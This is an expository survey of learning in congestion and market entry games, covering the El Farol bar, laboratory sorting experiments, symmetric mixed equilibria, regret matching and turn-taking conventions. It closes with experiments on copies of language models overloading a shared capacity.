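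Duffy and Hopkins point out that the average number of entrants lies between $c-1$ and $c$ in every equilibrium, so an experimenter who finds an average in this range learns little about which equilibrium, if any, the players have reached.

### The El Farol bar

Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) made a similar game famous. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. Arthur based the example on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. People cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. A forecast that they all share will be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes.

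Arthur simulated people who each had several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each week, a person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 visitors and 60% predicted fewer, but the rules in use kept changing.

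Nobody in Arthur's simulation randomises, because the rules he assigns and the starting conditions determine everything that follows. As on the two links, different behaviour can produce the same average. Attendance averages 60 if 100 people each go independently with probability 0.6, if 60 people always go and 40 never do, or if all 100 go together in three weeks out of five. Week-to-week variation distinguishes some of these cases, since the standard deviation of attendance is about 5 in the first, zero in the second and 49 in the third. Only individual records can show whether a particular person randomises.

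An average near capacity is also easy to reach. Arthur explains that if 70% of forecasts were above 60 for a while, only 30 people would come. This would favour forecasts near 30, which would bring people back. Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003), in *Shedding light on El Farol*, call the convergence of the average trivial and note that it requires no intelligence from the players. (Challet had earlier helped turn the bar problem into the minority game, in which players gain by choosing the less popular of two options.)

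*Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) treats the bar as an entry game whose payoff drops suddenly instead of gradually as attendance rises. A visitor receives a good payoff if at most $C$ people come and a bad one otherwise, and staying at home gives a payoff in between. Any outcome in which exactly $C$ people go is a strict equilibrium, so with 100 people and $C = 60$ there are more than $10^{28}$ pure equilibria.

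There is only one equilibrium in which everybody randomises. Each person is then indifferent between going and staying home, so the chance of finding room equals the payoff from staying home minus the payoff from a crowded night, divided by the payoff from an uncrowded night minus the payoff from a crowded one. If the payoff from staying home is exactly halfway between the other two, each person goes with probability about 0.6. If an uncrowded night beats staying home by three times as much as staying home beats a crowded night, the probability rises to about 0.63.

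### Why learners should sort

Whitehead uses a reinforcement rule developed by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, as do Duffy and Hopkins. Whitehead describes it with an urn of green and red balls. Each week, a person draws a ball and goes to the bar if it is green or stays at home if it is red. The person then puts the ball back and adds more of the same colour in proportion to the payoff received. Choices with high payoffs therefore become more likely, and each new experience has less effect as the urn fills.

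With this rule, play converges to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Duffy and Hopkins prove this for entry games in which $c$ is not a whole number, and Whitehead proves it for the bar. The mixed equilibria are saddles, as on two equal links, and the randomness in the players' draws prevents play from staying on the few paths that lead to them.

As on the two links, small differences between players grow. Suppose one of the six players in the entry game enters with probability 0.6 and the other five each enter with probability 0.2. The frequent entrant meets one other player on average, so entering pays 20 cents more than staying out. Each of the others meets 1.4 players on average, so entering pays 60 cents less. The frequent entrant therefore learns to enter more often, and the others learn to enter less often. Whitehead describes the same two feedback loops in the bar, where regulars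 tend to have a good time and occasional visitors to find it crowded.

The total number of entrants should settle well before individual players' choices do. Near the symmetric equilibrium, a deviation that all players share shrinks $N-1$ times as fast as differences between players grow, which is five times as fast for six players.

Reinforcement also slows as a player's urn fills. In the six-player game, each round adds about 8 to the urn, whichever choice the player made. Once two others always enter, a third entrant earns \$1.80 less than by staying out. Even so, if this player's urn started nearly empty, the odds of entering fall on average by only about 40% between rounds 10 and 100. Luck can separate players faster in the first few rounds, when the urn is small and one payoff can change it a lot. Duffy and Hopkins found in simulations that 100 rounds should allow a pronounced movement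 towards equilibrium, and that 150 would make little difference.

Duffy and Hopkins also analyse stochastic fictitious play, in which players consider what the other choice would have paid and usually pick the one that has paid better on average. This rule leads to sorting too, and much faster, but players keep making mistakes. At the level of noise Duffy and Hopkins use as typical, the two regular entrants would still stay out in about 11% of rounds, because entering earns them so little extra.

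### How far groups sort in the laboratory

In early experiments, the number of entrants came close to equilibrium, but players did not sort into those who always entered and those who always stayed out. *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (Erev and Rapoport, 1998) studied groups of 12 for 20 rounds. Duffy and Hopkins report that the average number of entrants in these groups approached equilibrium faster when players had more information, and that individuals alternated less between entering and staying out over time. The groups also moved closer to the symmetric mixed equilibrium, but they might not have stayed there, because that equilibrium is a saddle point, which play can approach before moving away.

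Other experiments, such as *Equilibrium play in large group market entry games* (1998), made sorting harder by changing the capacity, and therefore the right number of entrants, during a session. Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000) gave players two markets to choose from. Most players settled on a cutoff and entered when the combined capacity was above it, but then picked between the markets at random, with probabilities that reflected each market's capacity.

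Duffy and Hopkins kept the game fixed for 100 rounds. They recruited 54 students at the University of Pittsburgh and ran nine sessions with six players each, three under each of three conditions:

- With limited information, players saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing a game with other people.
- With aggregate information, players knew the payoff rule and saw after each round how many had entered.
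- With full information, they also saw which players had entered, identified by number.

Duffy and Hopkins measured sorting with the Gini coefficient, which shows how unequally the entries were spread among the six players. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if two players make all the entries. If all six players entered with probability 0.22, chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.3 over ten rounds.

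| Condition | Entrants per round in the last ten rounds, by session | Gini coefficient, all 100 rounds | Gini coefficient, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.1, 1.9, 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Aggregate | 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Full | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With full information, one group reached a pure equilibrium in round 54 and another in round 85, and each kept to its equilibrium until the end of the 100 rounds. The third group held a pure equilibrium only from round 63 to round 69, though by the end one of its players always entered and three never did. Exactly two of its players entered in each round from 61 to 70, but in two of those rounds one player replaced another, so the number of entrants can stay constant while players switch.

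With limited information, three or four players in each group entered in at most one of the last ten rounds, and one or two entered in more than half of them. Players sorted least clearly into those who entered and those who stayed out in the groups with aggregate information. Four players in each of these groups still entered some of the time during the last 50 rounds, and too many players entered. In one session's last ten rounds, an average of three players entered and the average payoff was \$6.70.

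While players were learning, their average payoff over 100 rounds was between \$7.47 and \$7.85 in all nine sessions, less than the \$8 that a player could have earned by never entering.

Whitehead looked for sorting in a related game with 132 students in Montreal, who played in groups of six for 100 rounds. Each round, a computer randomly paired the players within each group, and both players in a pair chose an action. In the simpler version, action A paid 260 against B but 80 against A, while B paid 360 against A and 120 against B. In a sorted group, two players always choose A and four always choose B, and either kind of player would earn less on average by switching.

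Group averages quickly approached the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game, but few people settled on one action. In the simpler version, Whitehead counted 12 of 36 players who settled when they saw only group totals, and 6 of 30 when they saw each member's past choices. In a version with three actions, the counts were 5 of 36 and 5 of 30, respectively. Most of those who settled chose B, which has the higher expected payoff against someone who picks at random. Some of them may therefore have chosen B because it looked best on its own, rather than because they had learned how the others played.

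### Two hundred rounds on two roads

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports a longer experiment at the University of Bonn. In each of 12 sessions, 18 students chose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. Travel time with $n$ drivers on a road was $6+2n$ units for the main road and $12+3n$ for the side road, and a driver's payoff was 40 minus the travel time. In every pure equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and six take the side road, and everyone earns 10. These equilibria are strict because a driver who switched roads alone would earn 7 or 8.

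In half of the sessions, drivers saw only their own travel time, and in the other half they also saw the time on the road they had not taken. The average number of drivers on the side road was 5.98 in the first group and 6.06 in the second, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the number fluctuated until the end of every session, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94.

On average, 4.82 drivers (about 27%) changed road each round when they saw only their own travel time, and 4.27 (about 24%) did when they saw the times on both roads. The symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each driver takes the main road with probability 0.68, predicts about 7.8 changes, 72% more than drivers made. It also predicts slightly larger fluctuations in the number of drivers on the main road, with a standard deviation of 1.98. So the drivers neither settled on one road each nor randomised as the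 equilibrium requires. Four of the 216 drivers never changed road.

In every session, drivers who changed roads more often tended to earn less, and Selten and colleagues conclude that attempts to do better by switching failed on average. One reason is that travel time rises linearly with the number of drivers, so a driver who never switched earned the payoff for that road's average load, about 10 per round. By the same formula, fluctuations as large as those observed reduced the average payoff to about 9.1 with less information and 9.25 with more, so the whole loss fell on drivers who changed roads.

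Even a driver who switched roads at random would earn less by switching, although the game doesn't charge for it. Suppose one driver takes the side road a third of the time while the average loads remain 6 and 12. Each road is more crowded than average when that driver is on it, with 6.67 drivers on the side road or 12.33 on the main road, and the driver's average payoff is about 8.9. The correlation between switching and low payoffs therefore doesn't show that people who switched misread the traffic.

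### What slows sorting down

Part of the explanation is that the experiments had too few rounds. In Duffy and Hopkins's limited condition, sorting became clear only towards the end of the 100 rounds, and they warn against using long-run theorems to predict behaviour in experiments, which are usually shorter. In the road experiment, road changes became less frequent over time in all six sessions where drivers saw both travel times, so these groups might have settled eventually. When drivers saw only their own time, road changes increased in two sessions, decreased in two and showed no clear trend in two, so there is no reason to expect that these groups would settle with more rounds.

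Weak incentives could also slow sorting, since a steady entrant in the six-player game earns only 20 cents more than someone who stays out. Duffy and Hopkins reply that the two choices must have similar payoffs in any equilibrium of this game, or people would want to switch. In the driving game, a driver who was the only one to leave the pure equilibrium would lose 20% or 30% of the payoff, yet those groups did not settle into it either. Weak incentives are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of slow sorting.

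More information does not always help players sort. Groups that saw who had entered sorted best, but those that saw only the number of entrants sorted less than those that saw just their own payoffs. Each condition had only three sessions, so the order of the two weaker conditions could be partly due to chance. Whitehead found no benefit from more detailed information, perhaps because random pairing made payoffs noisy.

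The advantage of full information is hard to explain with fictitious play or reinforcement learning, because neither model uses the identity of the entrants. Duffy and Hopkins found that when players could see the number of entrants, their choices followed what they would have earned by entering in rounds when they stayed out, as in fictitious play. With limited information, their choices followed what they had earned by entering, as in reinforcement learning.

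One possible explanation is that players with full information enter repeatedly to build a reputation and discourage others. Duffy and Hopkins found one clear candidate for this behavior, in the group that sorted first. Three players competed for the two places, and in rounds 31 to 40 their average payoff was \$6.20, the payoff for three entrants. Eventually one of them gave up. Compared with staying out, each of these ten rounds cost a player \$1.80, and winning a place brought only 20 cents a round, so a winner would have needed 90 rounds to recover the loss when only 60 were left.

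Exploration explains some of the switching, but the number of changes fell by only about 11% when Selten and colleagues made exploration unnecessary by showing both travel times. Most of the switching must have had another cause.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that players keep switching out of fairness, so that the same people don't have the better places every time. On the roads, all drivers earn the same in a pure equilibrium, so nobody needs to switch to make the outcome fair. In the entry game, six players who took turns as the sole entrant would each average \$8.37, more than in any equilibrium. Duffy and Hopkins saw no sign of such turn-taking and note that earlier experiments had not observed it either. In their limited condition, players did not know that others were involved, so they could not have been trying to be fair to them, yet they still took a long time to sort.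 However, none of these experiments measured fairness preferences directly.

Some people may settle on a way of reacting to payoffs instead of on one road. Selten and colleagues classified 44% of the drivers who changed road at least once as direct responders, who tended to change after a bad payoff. Another 14% tended to change after a good payoff, as if they expected others to crowd onto the road they had just taken. The remaining 42% showed no strong tendency either way.

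Selten and colleagues then simulated learners who reinforced four options: the main road, the side road, and each of the two ways of reacting. Over 200 rounds, the simulated drivers made 5.17 changes per round, close to the number real drivers made. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tried 12,100 combinations of starting weights and only one fitted all six of their measures. But the simulation shows how switching can last even when people are learning. Someone who has firmly learned to change road after a bad trip keeps moving between the roads. The proofs of sorting do not cover such learners, because they apply to people who reinforce the choices themselves. Arthur's bar-goers, who choose among forecasting rules, also never settle into fixed groups.

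## Identical players steered to one shared random strategy

In the road experiment, every driver earned the same in a pure equilibrium, so it didn't matter who took which road. When one resource is better than the other, a pure equilibrium can leave a player on the worse one permanently. A mixed equilibrium in which everyone uses the same probabilities treats all players alike, and learners can reach it if they add a penalty for differing from one another. But with two players, each can do worse in this equilibrium than the player stuck with the worse resource does in a pure one. Taking turns is just as fair and avoids this loss.

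### One good link and one poor link

Suppose two players share a good link, whose cost is twice its load, and a poor link, whose cost is three times its load. In a pure equilibrium, one player uses the good link at a cost of 2 and the other uses the poor link at a cost of 3. Moving to the good link would raise the second player's cost to 4, so the arrangement is stable and the players' costs remain unequal.

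In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player picks the good link with probability 0.8. The players share the good link in 64% of rounds and the poor link in another 4%, and each has an average cost of 3.6. That is worse than the cost of 3 for the player on the poor link in the pure equilibrium. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the two links, so the player's average cost equals that of always using the poor link. Using the poor link costs 3 when the rival uses the good link and 6 when the rival also uses the poor link, so the average cannot be below 3. If both players instead used 0.7, the shared probability that minimises their average cost, each would have an average cost of 3.55, which is only slightly better, and they would no longer be in equilibrium.

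The case for the mixed equilibrium is that identical players may have no way to decide who gets the good link. Cigler (2013), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems*, gives the example of two wireless sensors from the same production line that must share one frequency. The factory could program half its sensors to transmit in odd time slots and half in even ones, but a random pair would then clash half the time. Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, ask how a designer can program identical agents to behave differently. In their example with one resource and two players, the pure equilibria are efficient but unfair, and the mixed one is fair but inefficient.

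The symmetric equilibrium also removes the problem of choosing among equilibria. Michou and colleagues prove that if all players have the same options and costs strictly increase with load, exactly one set of probabilities for using each resource is an equilibrium when every player adopts it. Ten tasks on ten machines have more than 3.6 million pure equilibria but only one symmetric equilibrium, which each task can follow without being assigned a particular machine.

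### A penalty on disagreement

Independent learners leave the symmetric equilibrium because it is a saddle point of the expected potential. On the two equal links, if the players choose A with probabilities $1/2+u$ and $1/2+v$, the potential is $2.5+2uv$, which rises when both shift towards the same link and falls when they shift towards different links.

Michou and colleagues bend the downward curve upwards by adding a penalty to the potential:

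$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar x\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ lists player $i$'s probabilities of using each resource, $\bar x$ is the average of these lists over all players, and $\rho$ is the weight of the penalty. On the two links, it equals $\rho(u-v)^2/2$. It is zero when the players agree, so it leaves the symmetric equilibrium where it was. When they shift by $u$ in opposite directions, the total becomes $2.5+2(\rho-1)u^2$, which rises if $\rho$ is above 1. The mixed equilibrium is then the lowest point of the whole surface, and players who move downhill from any start end up there.

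The penalty must be heavier with more players and steeper costs. Let $\delta$ and $\Delta$ be the smallest and largest increases in a resource's cost when one more player joins it. A penalty weight above $\delta + \frac{n}{2}(\Delta-\delta)$ for every resource is enough. If costs are linear, the weight only needs to exceed the steepest slope. For ten players and a cost equal to the square of the load, $\delta$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is 19, so a weight above 83 is enough.

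A player cannot see the others' probabilities but can estimate their sum from the loads. Suppose one player chooses A with probability 0.8 and a rival chooses it with probability 0.3. The first player records $1/0.8 = 1.25$ whenever both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choose A in 24% of rounds, so the average record is 0.3, the rival's true probability. For each resource, the player then adds $\rho$ times the gap between their own probability and the estimated average to the estimated cost, and shifts probability away from resources where this total is high.

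### How fast the players get there, and what they must know

Michou and colleagues use step sizes proportional to $1/t$ in round $t$ and let exploration fade as $t^{-1/3}$. The expected squared distance between the players' probabilities and the equilibrium then shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-2/3}$, and the most any player could expect to gain by deviating shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Making that gain ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These bounds hold in every round and from any starting point, whereas the earlier polynomial guarantees for players with limited feedback apply to an average over rounds. The probabilities also converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

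The players can approach equilibrium no faster than their exploration rate shrinks. Suppose link A's cost equals its load and link B's cost is 3 more than its load. Both players should always use A, so the symmetric equilibrium is pure in this example. A player who explores with probability $\gamma_t$ still picks B with probability at least $\gamma_t/2$. Since B costs at least 2 more, the player could lower their expected cost by at least $\gamma_t$ by not exploring.

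The players never exchange messages, but they need more information than the drivers who see only their own delays. They must know how many players there are and see the load on every resource they use. If they know the cost functions, they can work out the load from the cost. For example, a phone that measures only its own bit rate would need to know a network's bandwidth to work out how many other devices are using it. The players also need to know enough about the costs to set $\rho$ and the step sizes.

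Even when everything works, the players still suffer the collisions that come with choosing at random. Ordinary learners on the two equal links would usually avoid these by settling on different links.

### A rival who never moves

The penalty can hurt a player whose rival does not use the same rule. Suppose the rival always takes A on the two equal links. A then costs the player 2 and B costs 1, so the player should always take B. But the penalty draws the player towards the rival's behaviour with a strength of $\rho(1-p)$, where $p$ is the player's probability of choosing A. This balances the cost difference of 1 when

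$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

With a weight of 2, the player keeps choosing A half the time. The average cost is 1.5 instead of 1, so the player's regret grows by half a unit per round, or about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. A heavier penalty is worse, and with a weight of 10 the player joins the rival on A in 90% of rounds. Michou and colleagues prove that regret grows in proportion to time for every weight above 1, which includes every weight their convergence theorem allows in this game.

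A weight of 2 is a special case because the penalised potential on the two links is then $2.5+u^2+v^2$. Its slope with respect to each player's probability depends only on that probability, so each player moves to one half whatever the other does.

The weight also determines whether a selfish rival gains by always taking A. A rival who does this has an average cost of $1+p$, or $2-1/\rho$. With a weight of 1.25, this is 1.2, compared with 1.5 at the mixed equilibrium, so the rival would gain by abandoning the rule and staying on A. With a weight of 4, it is 1.75, so the rival would lose. A weight high enough to prevent this exploitation also makes the penalty more costly to anyone whose rival never moves regardless of the weight.

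As a safeguard, Michou and colleagues suggest that each player keep a running estimate of their own regret and permanently drop the penalty if that estimate exceeds the level expected when everyone follows the rule, which is of order $t^{2/3}$ after $t$ rounds. The player then learns from costs alone and moves to B. This limits the player's loss, but when one link is better than the other, it would also give the better link to whoever refused to move.

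### Regret matching from identical starts

Identical players' strategies also stay identical if the players start with the same probabilities and always receive the same information. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* for regret matching, a rule with no step size to tune. For each choice, a player keeps a running total of how much better that choice would have done than the player's own strategy, then picks choices in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, regret matching⁺, resets any negative total to zero after each round.

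Suppose two players on the two equal links both start with a 0.9 probability of choosing A and update simultaneously, using each other's probabilities. After one round, A's total is 0 and B's is 0.72, so both players switch entirely to B, the worst place they could go. A's total then rises to 1, and their probability of choosing A goes to 0.58, 0.53 and 0.51 in the following rounds. The rule can overshoot badly while the totals are small, but rounds in which players could gain a lot by changing increase the totals, which makes the next changes smaller.

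Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in symmetric potential games, players who start with the same strategy and update simultaneously take on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds to reach an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. Their strategies stay identical, so together they act like a single player who increases the potential by adjusting the one strategy they all share.

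The result requires the players to be exactly alike. If the first player starts at 0.9 and the second at 0.8, both still jump to B, but by the fifth round their probabilities of choosing A are 0.56 and 0.47. After that, each player's move reinforces the other's, and they end up on different links. If both start at 0.9 but the second player updates after seeing the first player's new probability, the first moves to B and the second settles on A at once. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same $1/\epsilon^4$ order for players who take turns updating, in every potential game, but taking turns does not keep the players alike. Players who see only which link the rival took would also separate, because they would receive different information.

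Plain regret matching, without the reset, can be far slower. If a choice has built up a large negative total regret, the player ignores it until that total is positive again, even when it has become the best choice. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player games with identical payoffs in which this delay keeps growing, so reaching an approximate equilibrium takes exponentially many rounds. Regret per round still shrinks quickly in these games, so low regret is a poor guide to how soon players reach a Nash equilibrium.

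### Which mixed equilibria selfish learners can reach

Regret matching from identical starts and the consensus penalty both reach equilibria that independent, self-interested learners tend to leave. So and Ma study which mixed equilibria are stable under uncoupled learning, in which a player's rule cannot depend on the other players' payoffs or learning rules. Because players don't know how the others learn, So and Ma require an equilibrium to be stable for a whole family of rules that each move a player in a direction that improves their own payoff.

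The test uses the matrix of how changes in one player's probabilities affect the payoffs of another player's choices. As in the replicator dynamics, its diagonal blocks are zero, so if deviations shrink in one direction they must grow in another. The only exception is when all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, in which case play circles the equilibrium. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay imaginary for every rule in the family. They prove that if this holds throughout a region around a mixed equilibrium, no nearby joint change would make every player better off, counting only the part of each player's payoff that the player's own choice can affect.

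The mixed equilibrium of the two equal links fails the test. The relevant part of each player's payoff is $-2uv$, so both gain whenever one leans towards A and the other towards B. At either pure equilibrium, each player gets half a unit more than at the mixed one. The matrix has eigenvalues $+2$ and $-2$.

So and Ma then show what this means for players who make smoothed best replies, which favour the better choice without always taking it. On the two links, suppose the rival's behaviour makes A cost $d$ more than B. The smoothed reply then chooses A with odds of $e^{-d/\beta}$ to 1, where $\beta$ measures how insensitive the player is to costs. Each round, both players move a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards this reply. Close to the mixed equilibrium, the gap between their probabilities is multiplied in each round by

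$$1-\eta+\frac{\eta}{2\beta}.$$

This factor is above 1 whenever $\beta$ is below one half, however small $\eta$ is. Players with $\beta$ above one half are less sensitive, so a cost difference of 1 changes their odds by a factor of less than about 7.4, and they stay at fifty-fifty. More sensitive players separate, and at $\beta = 0.25$ one ends up choosing A about 98% of the time and the other about 2%.

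In matching pennies, by contrast, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players cannot both improve on the mixed equilibrium. So and Ma prove that smoothed best replies can get arbitrarily close to uniformly stable equilibria like this one if the players take small enough steps. In a congestion game the eigenvalues are always real, so a mixed equilibrium is uniformly stable only if they are all zero. This happens when only a single leftover player randomises, between two equally good resources.

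This result does not apply under the consensus penalty, because players accept higher costs to stay similar rather than simply pursuing their own payoffs. In the two-link game, this keeps them at an outcome that both would be better off leaving.

### Taking turns

Players can be treated equally without colliding if something outside the game coordinates them. In a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, a device draws an assignment at random and tells each player which resource to use, and nobody gains by disobeying. With the good and poor links, the device could toss a fair coin each round to decide who gets the good one. Disobeying would raise the cost from 3 to 4 for the player sent to the poor link and from 2 to 6 for the player sent to the good link.

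| Arrangement on the good and poor links | Average cost, first player | Average cost, second player | Rounds with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player keeps the good link | 2 | 3 | none |
| Mixed equilibrium (good link with probability 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 68% |
| Best shared probability (0.7), not an equilibrium | 3.55 | 3.55 | 58% |
| Shared coin or taking turns | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |

Players can also swap at fixed intervals instead of tossing a coin, which matters if frequent switching is a problem. Each player in the mixed equilibrium changes links in 32% of rounds, but players who swap every 100 rounds change links in only 1%.

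Kleinberg and colleagues note that load-balancing games also have correlated equilibria that are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. To produce a good outcome, the device has to recommend sensible assignments and be able to give different players different instructions.

Cigler removes the second requirement by having the players, instead of the device, work out who uses which resource. All players see the same signal, which can be unrelated to the game, such as a clock or the decimal part of a share price, and they learn a separate assignment for each of its values. In this setting, each resource serves only one player at a time, and players may also stay out. For each signal value, a player starts with a random resource. After a collision, the player gives it up with some probability, and a player who has given up watches a random resource and takes it if it is free. With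 one resource and one signal value, the expected time to settle grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

When two players compete for one channel and each gives up with probability one half after a collision, they take 2.5 rounds on average to settle who gets the channel for a given signal value. Each player is equally likely to win it. A player's share of the signal values typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points with ten values and about 5 with a hundred. The players randomise only while they learn, and their chance wins and losses largely cancel out across the signal values.

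This works only if the players cooperate, because a selfish player could keep using the channel until everyone else gave up. Cigler therefore looks for conventions that selfish players would follow. In earlier work by the economist V. Bhaskar, two identical players choose at random until their choices differ, then use that difference to decide their roles. Under the "bourgeois" convention, the winner keeps the resource for ever, while under the "egalitarian" convention, the players alternate.

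Cigler measures what identical players lose with the price of anonymity, which is the highest total payoff that any strategies could achieve divided by the total payoff when all players use the same strategy. Suppose two players share a channel, and each earns 1 by using it alone, 0 by staying out and −2 in a collision. In the mixed equilibrium, each player uses the channel with probability one third and earns 0 on average, the same as a player who never uses it, so the price of anonymity is infinite.

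The price of anonymity is infinite under the bourgeois convention too. The loser gets nothing forever, so the players fight over the channel until collisions cancel the whole value of winning. Under the egalitarian convention the players alternate, which makes losing the first round much less serious. If they value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now, solving Cigler's equations gives a price of anonymity of about 1.25. For larger groups with several resources, he proposes a "market" convention that combines a shared signal with a fixed charge for each successful use, and its price of anonymity is also finite.

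By taking turns, players can sustain assignments that are not equilibria of a single round. In the six-player market entry game, players who took turns as the only entrant would average \$8.37 a round, but a player who entered out of turn would gain 20 cents in that round. If the others then returned to the mixed equilibrium, which pays \$8, that player would lose an average of 37 cents in every later round. Players who care enough about the future would therefore keep to their turns.

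Tennenholtz and Zohar (2009), in *Learning equilibria in repeated congestion games*, extend this approach to players who do not know the cost functions at first and learn them from the costs they incur. They require the learning algorithms themselves to form an equilibrium, whatever the costs are, and to lead to an efficient outcome. They prove that this is possible for a broad class of congestion games without requiring players to randomise. The earlier learning equilibrium by Ashlagi and colleagues also reaches the lowest total cost, but it relies on mixed strategies.

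Identical players who see the same things and follow the same rule without randomness would always choose the same resource. Such a rule can only separate players who differ from the start, for example by having a numbered order. Two sensors that could compare serial numbers could agree at once on who transmits in the odd slots. Without such a label, they would have to choose at random until their choices first differed.

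## Language models sharing a limited capacity

Copies of one language model tend to make the same choice when they receive the same prompt, which makes it harder for them to spread out. In one set of experiments, groups of four models overloaded a shared resource in more than half of rounds, while four agents flipping coins would have overloaded it in less than a third. So far there is little sign that such groups settle into a lasting division of the resource unless their instructions encourage them to stick with their choices.

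### Why copies choose alike

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt, then draws one of those replies. Two copies with the same prompt draw independently from the same distribution. On the two equal links, they collide at least half the time, like any two players with identical probabilities. If the model always gives the same reply, they collide every time. Two copies can prefer different links only if their prompts differ, whereas two people might simply have different preferences.

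Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of a model give the same answer. They asked 16 models 12 questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a letter, and collected 50 replies per model to each question. One version of the prompt asked only for a valid answer. The others promised a reward for giving the same answer as another model, or for giving a different one. They also put the same questions to 301 people.

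| Instruction | Two copies of one model agree | Two different models agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The models clearly responded to the instruction to differ, but were much less successful than people. Results varied widely between models. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B 93% of the time.

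The models' written reasoning usually concluded, correctly, that they should choose something obscure, but copies looking for an obscure answer often find the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%, and to 4% when only one of the two copies used a list. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, also helped, but even at the highest setting people did better than the models. Telling a model that the other player was an exact copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

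Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave 13 models the same information about their opponents in games played once. They scored each result from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently. In a game with two players and two options that pay equally well, a score below −0.5 would mean that the players chose the same option more than three quarters of the time.

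Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two commercial models in the test, did far better and often came close to the best outcome. Copies with identical prompts could not do this in a game where all mismatched choices give the same payoff, because they would match at least as often as players at the random equilibrium. Something must therefore have distinguished the copies. One played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and the stronger models may have used those positions, much as two sensors could use their serial numbers.

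The models did worse in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested a congestion game between two teams of two or three agents, using only the 11 open models because of the cost. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, but eight of the other nine scored below zero. With three actions, even the best two scored slightly below zero.

Performance can also get worse when the prompt reveals that the same model plays both roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports this for games in which two players have to settle on a common convention.

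### Four agents and room for two

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a version of the bar problem in which agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource such as power or bandwidth. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of 1 or 2. Each agent saw the total number of requests in the last five to ten rounds and its own results. Some prompts also gave the agent a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

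Their yardstick is a group of $N$ agents who each request independently with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the capacity, so that demand equals capacity on average. For three agents and a capacity of 1, that probability is one third. The resource is overloaded unless no agent or exactly one agent makes a request, so the chance of an overload is

$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^3-3\cdot\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=\tfrac{7}{27}\approx 25.9\%.$$

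With four agents and a capacity of 2, each agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to make a request. The probability that three or four of them make a request, exceeding the capacity, is $(4+1)/16$, or 31.25%.

With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. With three agents and a capacity of 1, Mori and Johnson tested groups of larger models in which every agent had the same personality. Groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%.

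The yardstick is demanding because the agents were told to maximise their payoff, which does not reward the group for avoiding overload. An agent wins a round by requesting when there is room or by staying out when there is not, and otherwise loses. For four agents and a capacity of 2, each agent requests with probability 0.65 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, which produces an overload in 57% of rounds. Compared with this equilibrium, the smaller models did about as well as expected and only the larger ones did badly. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that maximising payoffs can raise the risk of overload, and say they chose their yardstick with safety in mind.

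| Way of choosing | Overload with three agents, capacity 1 | Overload with four agents, capacity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, as many regular users as places | 0% | 0% |
| Each requests with probability $C/N$ | 25.9% | 31.25% |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 50% | 57% |
| Smaller models | no comparable figure | 53.8% |
| Larger models | 25% to 89%, depending on personality | 72.5% |

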